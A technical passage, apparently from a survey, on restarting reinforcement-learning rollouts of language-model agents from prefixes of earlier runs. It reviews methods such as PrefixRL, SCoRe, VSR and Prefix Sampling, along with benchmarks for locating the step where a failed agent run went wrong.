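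A baseline that is a weighted average of the group's rewards can't help when every rollout gets the same reward, because the average equals that reward and every advantage is zero. Where the gradient can be estimated, the baseline reduces the noise around its correct value. A restart can create a signal where full rollouts have none, but that signal is for a different starting point. A trainer can use both methods.

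### Gradient measurements in PrefixRL

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on language models. Its method, PrefixRL, restarts from prefixes of successful solutions to hard mathematics problems, with the prefix masked. The paper compares PrefixRL with standard training from the bare problem and with an off-policy method that also trains on the stored solutions, reweighted to account for their low probability.

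At each iteration they took the gradient $g_t$ of the current batch and updated two running averages for every weight of the model,

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta v_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t^2,$$

with the square taken entry by entry. The length of $m_t$ is their estimate of the size of the average gradient. Their estimate of the noise is the square root of the sum of $v_t-m_t^2$ over all entries, with negative values set to zero. PrefixRL had a larger average gradient and a smaller standard deviation than both alternatives, and so a better signal-to-noise ratio. The off-policy run was the noisiest and had a sudden spike in the size of its gradient. Setlur and colleagues present these results as curves and give no figures for the size of the differences.

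PrefixRL's higher average is fairly convincing. A running average of noisy gradients retains some noise, which makes $m_t$ longer than it should be. If successive gradients were independent with a constant mean, the noise would add $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ times the variance to its squared length in expectation. Noise would therefore inflate the noisier run's average more, and PrefixRL was the less noisy run.

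The lower standard deviation is harder to interpret. Running averages mix sampling noise with changes in the policy between iterations, and each curve follows the policy its method trained. Three-quarters of the problems in PrefixRL's training mixture also came with prefixes, so an average batch contained less than half as many sampled tokens as in standard training. Setlur and colleagues attribute the lower variance to these shorter rollouts and the larger gradient to better starting states. Both explanations are plausible and match the length and reward factors in the chain of choices, but the measurement does not separate them. It also covers only single long answers, with no tools or environment.

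PrefixRL's better signal-to-noise ratio applies to the gradient for a mixture of prefixed and original problems. It does not show how accurately the batches estimate the gradient for the original problems alone. Setlur and colleagues call PrefixRL unbiased because, under their assumptions, its best policies are also best for the original problems. They also say that its gradients differ from those of standard training.

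A cleaner test would freeze one policy, draw many batches from the full-task start and many from the restart, and compare how much the gradient varies across batches in each set. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a procedure close to this to compare training objectives. It draws repeated batches from pools of rollouts, computes the gradient of each batch, and sums the variances of the gradient's entries. It also reports noise relative to signal for different numbers of rollouts. For restarts, the same procedure could compare equal numbers of tokens as well as equal numbers of rollouts, and record the share of uniform groups.

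The evidence that restarts reduce gradient variance in SCoRe is indirect. Lyu and colleagues removed the restarts, saw benchmark scores fall, and took this to show that shorter rollouts reduce the variance. Restarts could raise scores that way, but they could also do so by increasing the share of groups with mixed rewards, even if the gradient became noisier, as it does when the chain is shortened from eight choices to four.

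## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

Both remedies require identifying a step in a failed run, but "the step where it went wrong" can mean three things. The first wrong step is the earliest mistake, which may do little harm. The *decisive error* is the step whose correction would rescue the run. The *point of no return* is the step after which success is impossible. These are three different steps in a slightly modified version of the search run from the first section. Suppose the agent mistakes the film's year at step 2 and looks up the cast of another film, but its search at step 3 finds Gossett anyway. The chances of success below are invented.

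| Step | Action taken | Chance of success afterwards | Chance after a corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Search for the cast of the wrong film | 24% | 26% |
| 5 | Search for television roles only | 5% | 60% |
| 6 | Search for Fiddler | 3% | 50% |
| 7 | Search for the date of the series | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | Answer "Fiddler" | 0% | 100% |

The first wrong step is step 2, but correcting it would barely help. The point of no return is step 7, assuming that the agent never names a role it hasn't read about, because only the answer remains after that. Correcting the answer itself, at step 8, would always make the run succeed, but it would teach the agent nothing about how to find the answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows earlier benchmarks in defining the decisive error as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed. When success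 is a matter of chance, this definition needs a minimum probability of success after the correction. The decisive error is step 5 if that minimum is 50%, and step 2 if it is 25%.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled similar points in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels and two people checked each run. In one case, the agent's command to enter a code repository failed silently at step 2. By step 6 the agent had committed to building a website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23. Across the failed runs, the median length was 27 steps and the median decisive error came at step 7. The first visible sign came at about step 16, so the step where a failure shows is a poor guide to where it began.

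Zhao and colleagues call their version of the point of no return "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they saw no successful recovery afterwards. Another attempt from the same step might still have recovered. They also found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Many first wrong steps therefore don't prevent success, and restarting before every error will often train the agent on a decision that didn't cause the failure.

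### How SCoRe finds and replaces a step

SCoRe collects its corrections before reinforcement learning begins.

1. The student, after a short round of imitation training on the teacher's runs, attempts a new task to the end.
2. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, receives the question, the true answer and the whole run. If the student's answer is wrong, the teacher returns the number of the faulty step, an explanation and a suggested correction.
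3. A further prompt gives the teacher the earlier steps and the failure analysis, and asks for one replacement step. It forbids a complete solution and tells the teacher not to write as though it were correcting a mistake.
4. The student continues from the prefix and the replacement. If it goes wrong again, the teacher corrects a later step, with at most five attempts per task.

Lyu and colleagues show the teacher the whole run because many actions can be judged right or wrong only from what happens later. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a live monitor supports this choice. The monitor, a model given only the beginning of each run and not its outcome, detected at most 28.8% of the failures that had already become unrecoverable.

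Most tasks that needed help took one correction, and very few took more. On tasks that needed one, an intervention used an average of 811 tokens in mathematics and 1,260 in search. On tasks that needed two, the averages were 1,275 in mathematics and 2,046 in search. These figures count the prompt and the teacher's output but not the student's continuations.

In one worked case, the student must find an angle in a figure made of two isosceles triangles. It computes 180° − 2 × 22.5° = 135° but assigns the result to the wrong angle. The teacher replaces this step with the correct value, 22.5°, and the student goes on to the right answer, 45°. The correction is easy to check with elementary geometry. But the mistake came in the first working step, so the prefix contains only the student's plan, and restarting from there saves almost no work.

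The other case is less convincing. The question is which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned, and the reference answer is the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The student identifies Deep Purple, searches for awards won by the singer Ian Gillan, and answers with an Ivor Novello Award that members of the band did win. The teacher marks this answer as the first error and replaces it with a search for "Deep Purple Rock and Roll Hall of Fame", and the student then reads the result and repeats it.

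Nothing in the student's searches pointed to the Hall of Fame. The teacher had seen the answer and put it into the correction. Which step was the first error is also debatable, because the search for Gillan alone already narrowed the question from the band to one member, and SCoRe keeps that search as part of the correct prefix. The student's success shows that it can copy an answer from a search result, but it is little evidence of whether the two steps before that were sound.

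### What success after a correction proves

A correct final answer shows that at least one path leads from the prefix to success. It does not show that the student can find that path alone, because the teacher wrote one step of it. SCoRe's restarts begin at the prefix $h$, before that step. If $a'$ is the teacher's replacement, the student's pass rate from there satisfies

$$V(h)\ \ge\ \pi_\theta(a'\mid h)\,Q(h,a').$$

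SCoRe's check shows that $Q(h,a')$, the chance of success after the replacement, is above zero. If the student would write an equivalent step only once in a hundred attempts and then succeed half the time, these successes would add only 0.5 percentage points to its pass rate. If it couldn't succeed any other way, all eight attempts would fail in 96% of groups of eight.

The student's success also doesn't prove that the teacher named the right step. Suppose the teacher overlooks step 5 of the search run, the television-only search, and replaces step 6 with a search for film roles. The student then has a 50% chance of succeeding. If it does, the prefix that includes step 5 is treated as verified, even though its pass rate is only 5%. Naming a step too early does less damage, because the prefix is still sound and the student just has more left to do.

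A correction can also appear to work by luck. If a student succeeds on 20% of continuations whatever the teacher writes, the chance that at least one of five useless corrections passes is 67%. A fair test would also run several continuations from the student's original step and compare the success rates. SCoRe has no such control, although it repeats corrections only a few times, which limits the problem.

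A failure after a correction is just as ambiguous, because the student may make a new mistake after a sound correction. Lyu and colleagues label a task "Hard-to-Teach" when five corrections do not lead to success. On 200 such tasks held out of training, the student solved 17.3% in mathematics and 20.4% in search after imitation training alone. After reinforcement learning, it solved 24.3% and 26.3%. The label therefore reflected the student's ability at the time, and a slightly better student could solve many of these tasks.

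### Three meanings of "verified"

Papers on restarts use "verified prefix" for several kinds of check, which support different conclusions.

| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person or model reads the prefix and finds no error | The steps look sound | Whether the reader missed an error, and whether the policy can finish |
| The prefix comes from a successful run | Success was possible for whoever produced that run | Whether the current policy can finish, and whether the run later repaired an error in the prefix |
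| The current policy succeeds in some sampled continuations | The policy's pass rate is above zero | How far above zero, and whether every step was sound |

SCoRe combines the teacher's judgment with a successful run, though the run is weaker evidence because the teacher wrote part of it. PrefixRL relies on successful runs. Sampled continuations are the most useful check for a trainer because they measure the current policy's pass rate from a given step, but the measurement becomes outdated as the policy changes.

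### How many continuations a test needs

One success is enough to show that a prefix's pass rate is above zero, but a run of failures still leaves a wide range of rates possible. If all eight continuations fail, the pass rate could plausibly be as high as 31%, because a prefix with that rate would produce eight failures 5% of the time.

Telling a weak prefix from a good one takes more samples. Suppose a prefix has a pass rate of either 10% or 30%, and the trainer accepts it if at least $c$ of $n$ independent continuations succeed. The binomial distribution gives the exact error rates.

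| Continuations $n$ | Accept with at least $c$ successes | A 10% prefix passes | A 30% prefix fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 19% | 26% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 24% |
| 25 | 6 | 3% | 19% |
| 33 | 7 | 4% | 9% |

Keeping the error rates below 5% and 20% respectively requires a sample of at least 25, or 33 if the second limit is lowered to 10%. A single GRPO group of eight gives only a rough indication.

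Testing whether a particular step did the damage is more expensive, because both pass rates are unknown. The trainer has to compare continuations that keep the original step with continuations that replace it. To detect a difference between 10% and 30% with the same 5% and 20% limits, the standard normal approximation gives

$$n\approx\frac{\big(1.645\sqrt{2(0.2)(0.8)}+0.842\sqrt{(0.1)(0.9)+(0.3)(0.7)}\big)^2}{(0.3-0.1)^2}\approx 49$$

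continuations on each side, or 98 in all. In the search task, 25 continuations from the start of step 5 take up to 100 steps, and testing all eight possible starting points this way takes up to 900. It is therefore sensible to let a model suggest a step and to spend continuations on checking the suggestion.

The case for running such tests is still strong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that labeling a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the environment at the step being tested, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the agent continue.

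They also show how restoring a state can go wrong. In a test environment whose tools fail at random, they restored snapshots of 24 states and ran a fixed sequence of actions, with no language model involved. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had not saved the position of the random number generator. Copies with the same seed still agreed with each other in every state, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. New random tool failures are harmless, and even desirable, when estimating a pass rate. But if all 25 continuations share one seed, they meet the same tool failures and provide much less information than 25 independent samples.

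### How accurately models find the error

Several benchmarks measure how often a model names the step labeled as decisive. The best known, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, labeled by people. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked twelve models directly to name this step. On the shorter runs, which average 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best, naming the exact step in 52% of cases. On the longer runs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 39%, compared with 36% for the newer Opus 5. Judging by the percentages, the test included only 28 long runs, so the two Claude models differ by a single run.

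The weakness may lie partly in how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method found the faulty step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the best of three ways of prompting the same model found it in 14%.

More elaborate procedures can find the exact step more often. *DeFA* first maps how each step used earlier results, then traces suspected errors forwards and backwards through that map. With the model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model was simply prompted to read the whole run and answer. The gap is much smaller if near misses count. *DeFA* came within one step in 57.1% of runs and within three in 71.7%, compared with 46.7% and 68.5% for the simple prompt.

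SCoRe's teacher works much like the simple prompt, but its task is easier because there is only one agent, at most eight steps, and a known answer. These scores don't show whether a near miss falls before or after the actual mistake. For a restart, late misses are the harmful ones because they leave the error in the prefix. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that scoring steps independently tends to favor late steps, because steps that inherit a mistake can look worse than the mistake itself.

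Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failed runs. On a sample of 300 text runs, *DeFA* reached 80.3% and the simple prompt 69.7%, again with GLM-5.2. The benchmark's builders create each failure by instructing the agent to make an error at a chosen step, so its location is known. But these deliberate errors leave traces in the wording of the agent's reasoning. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word-frequency classifier that evaluates the reasoning at each step without comparing it with other steps. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. On the 311 runs, three language models prompted without special training scored between 56% and 59%.

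Such a classifier would be of little use to SCoRe, whose student models make natural errors. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural errors, Xu and Gao found that a similar word classifier located 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. These figures are rough, because the natural group has only 55 failures and a different mix of tasks, but they are still a reason to test any error-finder on natural failures before using it to choose restart points.

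### FAULT: diagnosing errors during training

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that locates errors throughout training. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first diagnoses a set of runs, and the policy learns to write similar diagnoses. The policy then diagnoses its own finished runs. For each error it gives a type, a step number and an exact quotation, and a program discards the entry if the quotation does not appear in that step. This check catches invented evidence, but the policy can still misjudge a passage it quotes correctly.

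FAULT then estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. A run with more harmful errors per step gets a larger total penalty, which the method divides among the diagnosed steps in proportion to their harm scores. If one step has a score of 1 and another has a score of 0.25, they receive 80% and 20% of the penalty. The diagnoses get no gradient from the reward, so the policy is not directly rewarded for reporting fewer errors.

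To test whether the heaviest penalties fall on the step where a run went wrong, Zhu and colleagues took 300 failed FAULT runs from ALFWorld, all 30 steps long. They gave another model, Qwen3.8-Max, the actions and feedback but not the penalties, and had it mark the decisive error. They did the same for 300 runs from agents trained with GiGPO and 48 from agents trained with GRPO. They then ranked each run's steps by penalty and scored the run by the reciprocal of the marked step's rank, allowing an error of one step. A score of 1 means the heaviest penalty fell within that margin, and 0.5 means the second heaviest did.

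| | FAULT | GiGPO | GRPO | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 300 | 300 | 48 | – |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.494 | 0.303 | 0.306 | 0.266 |
| Heaviest penalty within one step | 34.1% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 9.9% |

FAULT's heaviest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in 82 of the 300 runs, while GiGPO's did so in 21. GiGPO's usually came later, by a median of five steps. GRPO's uniform credit beats random order here only because the training recipe also penalises invalid actions.

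FAULT is clearly better than the alternatives on this test, but in about two-thirds of failed runs its heaviest penalty is still more than one step away from the marked error. The marks are also uncertain, because a language model judge chose them and nobody corrected the marked steps and reran the task. When the judge labelled 48 runs again, its new choice was within one step of the old one in 75% of them. The comparison may also favor FAULT, because its penalties, like the marks, come from a language model reading the run. Both could pick the same step because it looks like a mistake, even if it didn't cause the failure.

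A 4-billion-parameter model trained with FAULT solved 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO and 73.9% for GiGPO. Part of this gain comes from learning to write diagnoses, which improves the policy before reinforcement learning starts. In a fairer comparison, where GRPO and GiGPO started from the same diagnosis-trained model, they reached 71.6% and 80.6%, which cuts FAULT's lead over GRPO by more than half.

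On search questions, where runs have at most four steps, FAULT averaged 43.8%, below the 45.7% and 46.5% of these two stronger baselines. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in such short runs the outcome reward already comes close to the error. The ALFWorld results suggest that imperfect error-finding can still help in long runs, though the experiments do not separate the effect of where the penalties are placed from the effects of the other changes.

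When a program decides whether a run succeeded, its checks can replace the judge. In *VICT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split such a program into separate conditions, such as whether a flight booking has the right route and whether it stays within budget. They then use the log to link each condition to the actions that met or broke it, and leave the credit unchanged when the log is unclear. They claim only that a linked action is eligible for credit, not that it caused the outcome. The approach needs a task with conditions that can be traced to actions. In the Gossett question, the only check compares the final answer with "Gunnery Sergeant Emil Foley", so it would point to step 8 and not to the search at step 5.

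## Choosing the step to restart from

SCoRe restarts just before the first error because its teacher has already identified that step. But any step in a run can be a restart point, and several newer methods choose one without diagnosing an error.

| Rule | Where new rollouts begin | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| First error | Just before the step that a judge blames | A failed run and a reliable judge |
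| Random cut | After any step, with equal probability | A stock of saved runs |
| Sliding start | Near the end of a successful run, then steadily earlier | A successful run |
| Pass-rate target | Where about half of the continuations succeed | Repeated measurements of the pass rate |
| Outcome uncertainty | At many steps, most often where the outcome is hardest to predict | An estimate of the uncertainty at each step |

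These rules sometimes choose the same step. Suppose a weaker version of the search agent answers correctly 10% of the time from the bare question, 50% of the time once it has identified Gossett at step 4, and 90% of the time once it has read a full list of Gossett's roles at step 6. If a run goes wrong at step 5, the first-error rule and the pass-rate target both restart after step 4. A sliding start begins later in the run, where nearly every continuation succeeds, and eventually moves back to step 4. A random cut restarts there in only some rollouts.

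The first-error rule and a pass-rate target lead to different restart steps when the prefix has no errors but the agent still rarely succeeds from it. If the agent succeeded only 3% of the time after a correct step 4, the first-error rule would still restart there, and in 78% of groups of eight, all eight runs would fail. A trainer with a pass-rate target would look for a later step on a successful run.

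### Reverse curricula and Go-Explore

Starting near the goal and working backwards is an old idea in robotics. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces it to Asada and colleagues, who in 1996 trained a robot to shoot a ball into a goal. In 2002 Kakade and Langford proved that practising from well-chosen restart states can improve performance on the original task, but they gave no practical way to choose the states.

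*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to choose starting states for simulated robots. The method needs a single state in which the task is complete, such as a key already turned in its lock. The robot makes short bursts of random movements from that state to find nearby ones, then practises from those. The trainer keeps the states from which the robot succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time and begins the next random movements from them, so practice starts farther from the goal as the robot improves.

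With starts spread evenly over the workspace, the trained robot succeeded about 2% of the time on the key task and 10% on a task of placing a ring on a peg. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. When Florensa and colleagues removed the 10–90% filter, the robot learned more slowly but still did better than with evenly spread starts, so moving the starts backward and filtering them each helped.

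This method depends on reversibility, since the robot must be able to return to the goal from the states it reaches by moving away at random. A language agent has no equivalent, because random changes to a correct answer don't produce a half-finished investigation. Methods for language models therefore move the starting point backwards along a recorded successful run, as R3 does (see the section on PPO-style training).

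*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) addresses games for which no successful run is provided. Its algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of visited game states. It picks a promising one, restores the simulator to that state, explores with random actions, and adds any new kinds of state to the archive. Ordinary exploration often fails to get back to a promising state because its random actions also disrupt the steps needed to reach it. Restoring the state makes those steps unnecessary.

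The successful runs that Go-Explore finds are brittle, so a second phase uses a form of sliding start, known as the backward algorithm, to train a policy that can cope with randomness. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, the resulting policies scored 43,791 on average, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method.

Some evidence suggests that the sliding start also suits language agents. *Where to Start, How to Move* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. With the same rule for moving the starting point, training worked better when that point was first placed at the end of a successful run than at the beginning. Allowing cuts between individual tool calls, instead of only between whole turns, did not consistently help by itself.

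A sliding start works best if the task gets steadily easier along the run, which may not be the case. *Where It Breaks* (2026) trained a vision-language agent to play Pac-Man and found that small changes in the restart position could make the rest of the game much easier. This made the difficulty hard to set, so it used restarts only in the last of seven training stages. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) restarts a card-game agent from its own past runs, including failed ones, where a later state may well be harder than an earlier one. It distributes restarts according to where complete runs tend to fail. This is similar to the first-error rule, but it relies on statistics across runs instead of a judge.

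### How often to restart from each state

Wang and colleagues asked which choice of restart states gives the least noisy estimate of the full-task gradient, and their algorithm, VSR, approximates the answer. The derivation starts from the weighted estimate in the section on variance, with weight $d(s)/\mu(s)$ for a state $s$ that the policy visits with frequency $d(s)$ and the trainer samples with probability $\mu(s)$. Let $z$ be the score of the action taken at $s$, $b(s)$ the baseline, and

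$$M(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b(s))^2\,\|z\|^2\mid s\big].$$

The variance of the weighted estimate is then

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\mu(s)}\Big)^2M(s)-\|\nabla J\|^2=\sum_s\frac{d(s)^2M(s)}{\mu(s)}-\|\nabla J\|^2 .$$

Only the sum on the right depends on $\mu$. The probabilities $\mu(s)$ add up to 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_s d(s)\sqrt{M(s)}\Big)^2\le\sum_s\frac{d(s)^2M(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

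and the two sides are equal when $\mu(s)$ is proportional to $d(s)\sqrt{M(s)}$. That is the best allocation. Statisticians call it Neyman allocation and use it to decide how many people to survey in each part of a population.

Two assumptions simplify it. Within a state, the size of the score must be unrelated to the reward. The best baseline is then the average reward, and $M(s)=G(s)\,\sigma(s)^2$, where $G(s)$ is the average squared length of the score and $\sigma(s)=\sqrt{p(s)(1-p(s))}$ is the standard deviation of the reward at pass rate $p(s)$. If $G$ is also the same at every state, the allocation becomes

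$$\mu^*(s)\propto d(s)\,\sigma(s).$$

Compared with ordinary sampling, this lowers the variance by $G$ times the variance of $\sigma$ across visited states.

The second assumption is doubtful for language models. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule still beats ordinary sampling when the scale of the gradient varies between states, provided that the ratio of the scale's standard deviation to its mean is below two-thirds of the standard deviation of $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 0.5, its standard deviation is at most 0.25, so the scale's standard deviation can be no more than about 17% of its mean. The approximation behind Li and colleagues' token baseline implies much larger differences between tokens. The rule can still help when Wang and colleagues' condition fails, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

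### A three-state example

As an example of the rule, suppose that 20 of every 100 runs by the weaker search agent identify Gossett and 10 reach the full list of roles.

| State | Visits per 100 runs | Pass rate | $\sigma$ | Share of visits | Best share | Share in VSR's replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 100 | 10% | 0.3 | 77% | 70% | 26% |
| Gossett identified (after step 4) | 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 15% | 23% | 42% |
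| All roles listed (after step 6) | 10 | 90% | 0.3 | 8% | 7% | 32% |

The products of visits and $\sigma$ are 30, 10 and 3, so the best shares are 70%, 23% and 7%. The middle state's share rises and the other two fall, which lowers the sum in the variance formula by only about 5%, from $0.115\,G$ to $0.109\,G$.

The result is similar for a harder task. If only 2 runs in 100 found Gossett and half of those succeeded, the rule would restart from that state about one-tenth as often as from the bare question. That rate is five times the state's share of visits but still a small part of the training. The derivation therefore gives little support for using a large share of rollouts on prefixes that the agent rarely reaches.

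Practical VSR does spend heavily on them, as the last column shows. Neither $d$ nor $\sigma$ is known for a language model, so VSR uses cheap substitutes. It saves prefixes from recent successful runs and gives each one an estimated pass rate

$$\hat p=(1-\alpha)\,p_0+\alpha,$$

where $p_0$ is the pass rate of the group that started from the full task, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the run that the prefix covers. It then replays prefixes in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, masks them, and runs ordinary GRPO or GiGPO on the continuations. The rest of the batch starts from the full task.

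The last column follows from these rules. Saving only successful runs multiplies each state's share by its pass rate, so the store receives 10 copies of the bare question, 10 of the Gossett state and 9 of the list. Their estimated pass rates are 10%, 55% and 77.5%, and weighting each copy by its score gives shares of 26%, 42% and 32%.

Practical VSR is biased, partly because it doesn't sample states in proportion to $d\sigma$ and never estimates the weight that would correct for the distribution it does use. If it did sample in proportion to $d\sigma$, the correcting weight $d/\mu$ would be proportional to $1/\sigma$, a factor GRPO supplies when it divides by the group's standard deviation. VSR also trains on every token of the continuation, while the derivation credits one action at each sampled state.

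On hard tasks, where $p_0$ is near 0, $\hat p$ is approximately $\alpha$, so VSR cuts most often halfway through a successful run. The most common cut moves to a third of the way through when $p_0$ is 0.25, and to the beginning once $p_0$ reaches 0.5. This produces a reverse curriculum without a schedule. For a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard mathematics problems, the measured success rate rose roughly in line with $\alpha$, although individual problems varied widely. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between the score and the measured uncertainty was 0.44.

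### What VSR gained, and from which part

Two small Qwen2.5 models learned Sokoban and three levels of BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms. VSR started 30% of the runs in each batch from saved prefixes, all taken from the agent's own successful runs.

| Success rate | Sokoban, 1.5B | BabyAI, 1.5B | Sokoban, 3B | BabyAI, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.4% | 14.1% | 17.2% | 14.9% |
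| GiGPO | 12.7% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 42.9% |
| GiGPO with VSR | 18.8% | 47.6% | 25.9% | 49.1% |

Most of the largest gain comes from replaying saved prefixes, not from scoring them. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model on BabyAI restarted from uniformly random saved prefixes, its success rate rose from 30.4% to 46.1%. Scoring the prefixes added another 1.5 points. Over three runs of each version, Wang and colleagues got an average of 48.2% ± 2.4 with scoring (47.6, 50.8 and 46.1) and 44.0% ± 4.3 without it (46.1, 39.1 and 46.9). The single run at 39.1% accounts for much of the difference. Scoring may help, but three runs are too few to establish that.

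Keeping the stored prefixes up to date mattered more. A single run that filled the store early in training and then froze it had a success rate of only 36.7%.

At equal numbers of updates, the smaller model generated 39.3 million tokens with VSR and 81.3 million without, a saving of 52%. The larger model generated 34.4 million with VSR and 36.3 million without. Skipped prefixes can explain only part of the smaller model's saving. Only 30% of the starting points came from the store, so skipping prefixes would have saved at most about 30%, even if the continuations had zero length. The agent must also have taken fewer steps or written less at each one.

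In mathematics, VSR started with prefixes from successful runs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.2% on six benchmarks before any training, 36.1% after GRPO and 37.6% after VSR. Llama-3.2-3B gained more from VSR, rising from 15.7% to 19.1%, and scored 15.4% after GRPO.

Two control runs with the Llama model help explain that gain. Moving rollouts between problems without restarts gave 15.0%, so reallocation alone was not enough. Restarting at random from a fixed set of DeepSeek-R1 prefixes gave 17.1%, which is about half of VSR's improvement over GRPO. Most of the remaining gap comes from one benchmark, MATH500, where VSR scored 54.0% and the random restarts 43.7%. On the other five benchmarks, VSR averaged 12.1% and the random restarts 11.7%.

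### Steering the pass rate towards 50%

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the visitation frequency and aims directly for groups in which half of the rollouts succeed. A group of $N$ rollouts with $k$ successes contains $k(N-k)$ pairs of one success and one failure. With $N=8$, that is 16 pairs at four successes, 15 at three or five, 12 at two or six, and 7 at one or seven. The average squared advantage is proportional to this count in the paper's version of GRPO, which subtracts the mean of the other seven rewards from each reward and does not divide by the standard deviation.

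The case for a 50% pass rate is weaker in plain GRPO, where only the share of mixed groups matters. For groups of eight, that share is still 90% at a pass rate of 25% and 66% at 12.5%. Missing the 50% target moderately therefore loses little.

Prefix Sampling sorts the groups that start from the full task by their number of successes. It discards groups in which all eight rollouts failed or all eight succeeded, and trains normally on the others. If only one or two rollouts succeeded, it also saves a successful run and restarts from a prefix of it to make the task easier. If six or seven succeeded, it restarts from a prefix of a failed run to make the task harder. Longer prefixes change the difficulty more.

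A separate feedback controller sets the prefix length for each of the four kinds of unbalanced group. Take groups with one success in eight. The controller begins with half of the successful run and a running average of 0.5. After each restarted group with pass rate $p$, it updates the average to

$$\hat p\leftarrow 0.95\,\hat p+0.05\,p .$$

The controller leaves the prefix length unchanged while $\hat p$ stays between 0.47 and 0.53. If restarted groups succeed only 30% of the time, the average $\hat p$ drops to 0.463 after four of them, and the controller lengthens the prefix from 50% to 55% of the run. It then waits five more updates before changing the length again. In one mathematics experiment, the prefixes for these groups eventually reached 90% of the run.

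The average pass rate was close to the target, but pass rates varied widely between groups. In that experiment, 26.8% of restarted groups were still uniform (all successes or all failures), compared with 51.3% of baseline groups. If every prefix had a true pass rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups would be uniform. Some prefixes must therefore make success nearly certain and others nearly impossible, and a controller that uses only the average pass rate cannot correct this.

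Prefix Sampling mainly made training faster. The table compares each run's best score on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025).

| Model and benchmark | Baseline's best score | Prefix Sampling's best score | Speed-up in reaching the baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 27.4% at step 300 | 29.5% at step 220 | 2.01× |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% at step 410 | 42.2% at step 290 | 1.55× |
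| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% at step 260 | 67.9% at step 190 | 1.23× |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 66.5% at step 230 | 66.2% at step 140 | 1.68× |

The speed-ups are in total running time, and for software repairs they include the effect of shorter training steps (see two sections below). Only the 14-billion-parameter model reached a clearly higher score. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also report gains of 5 to 11 points, but they measured these at the step where Prefix Sampling peaked, when the baseline was still improving.

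### Do prefixes have to be sound?

An ablation with the 4-billion-parameter model compared how many training steps it took for the score on ordinary training problems to peak. The baseline took 211 steps. Head starts alone took 186, a speed-up of 1.13×, while head starts and handicaps together took 110, a speed-up of 1.92×. Using both but always cutting each run at its halfway point took 131 steps, a speed-up of 1.61×.

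So on these problems a method that used only successful prefixes missed most of the benefit. A failed prefix can also be useful for training, as in a problem about how many of 50 students can score strictly above the class mean. Seven of eight rollouts gave the right answer, 49, and one answered 25, reasoning that only half of a class can be above average. Prefix Sampling restarted from that false claim, and four of the eight continuations rejected it and found the right answer, so the agent was rewarded for noticing an error in its own reasoning.

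This is evidence against the view that restarts work because their prefixes are sound. A useful prefix leaves both success and failure possible, and an unsound prefix can do that if the agent is able to recover. Recovery is also worth practising, since most of the successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' study needed it.

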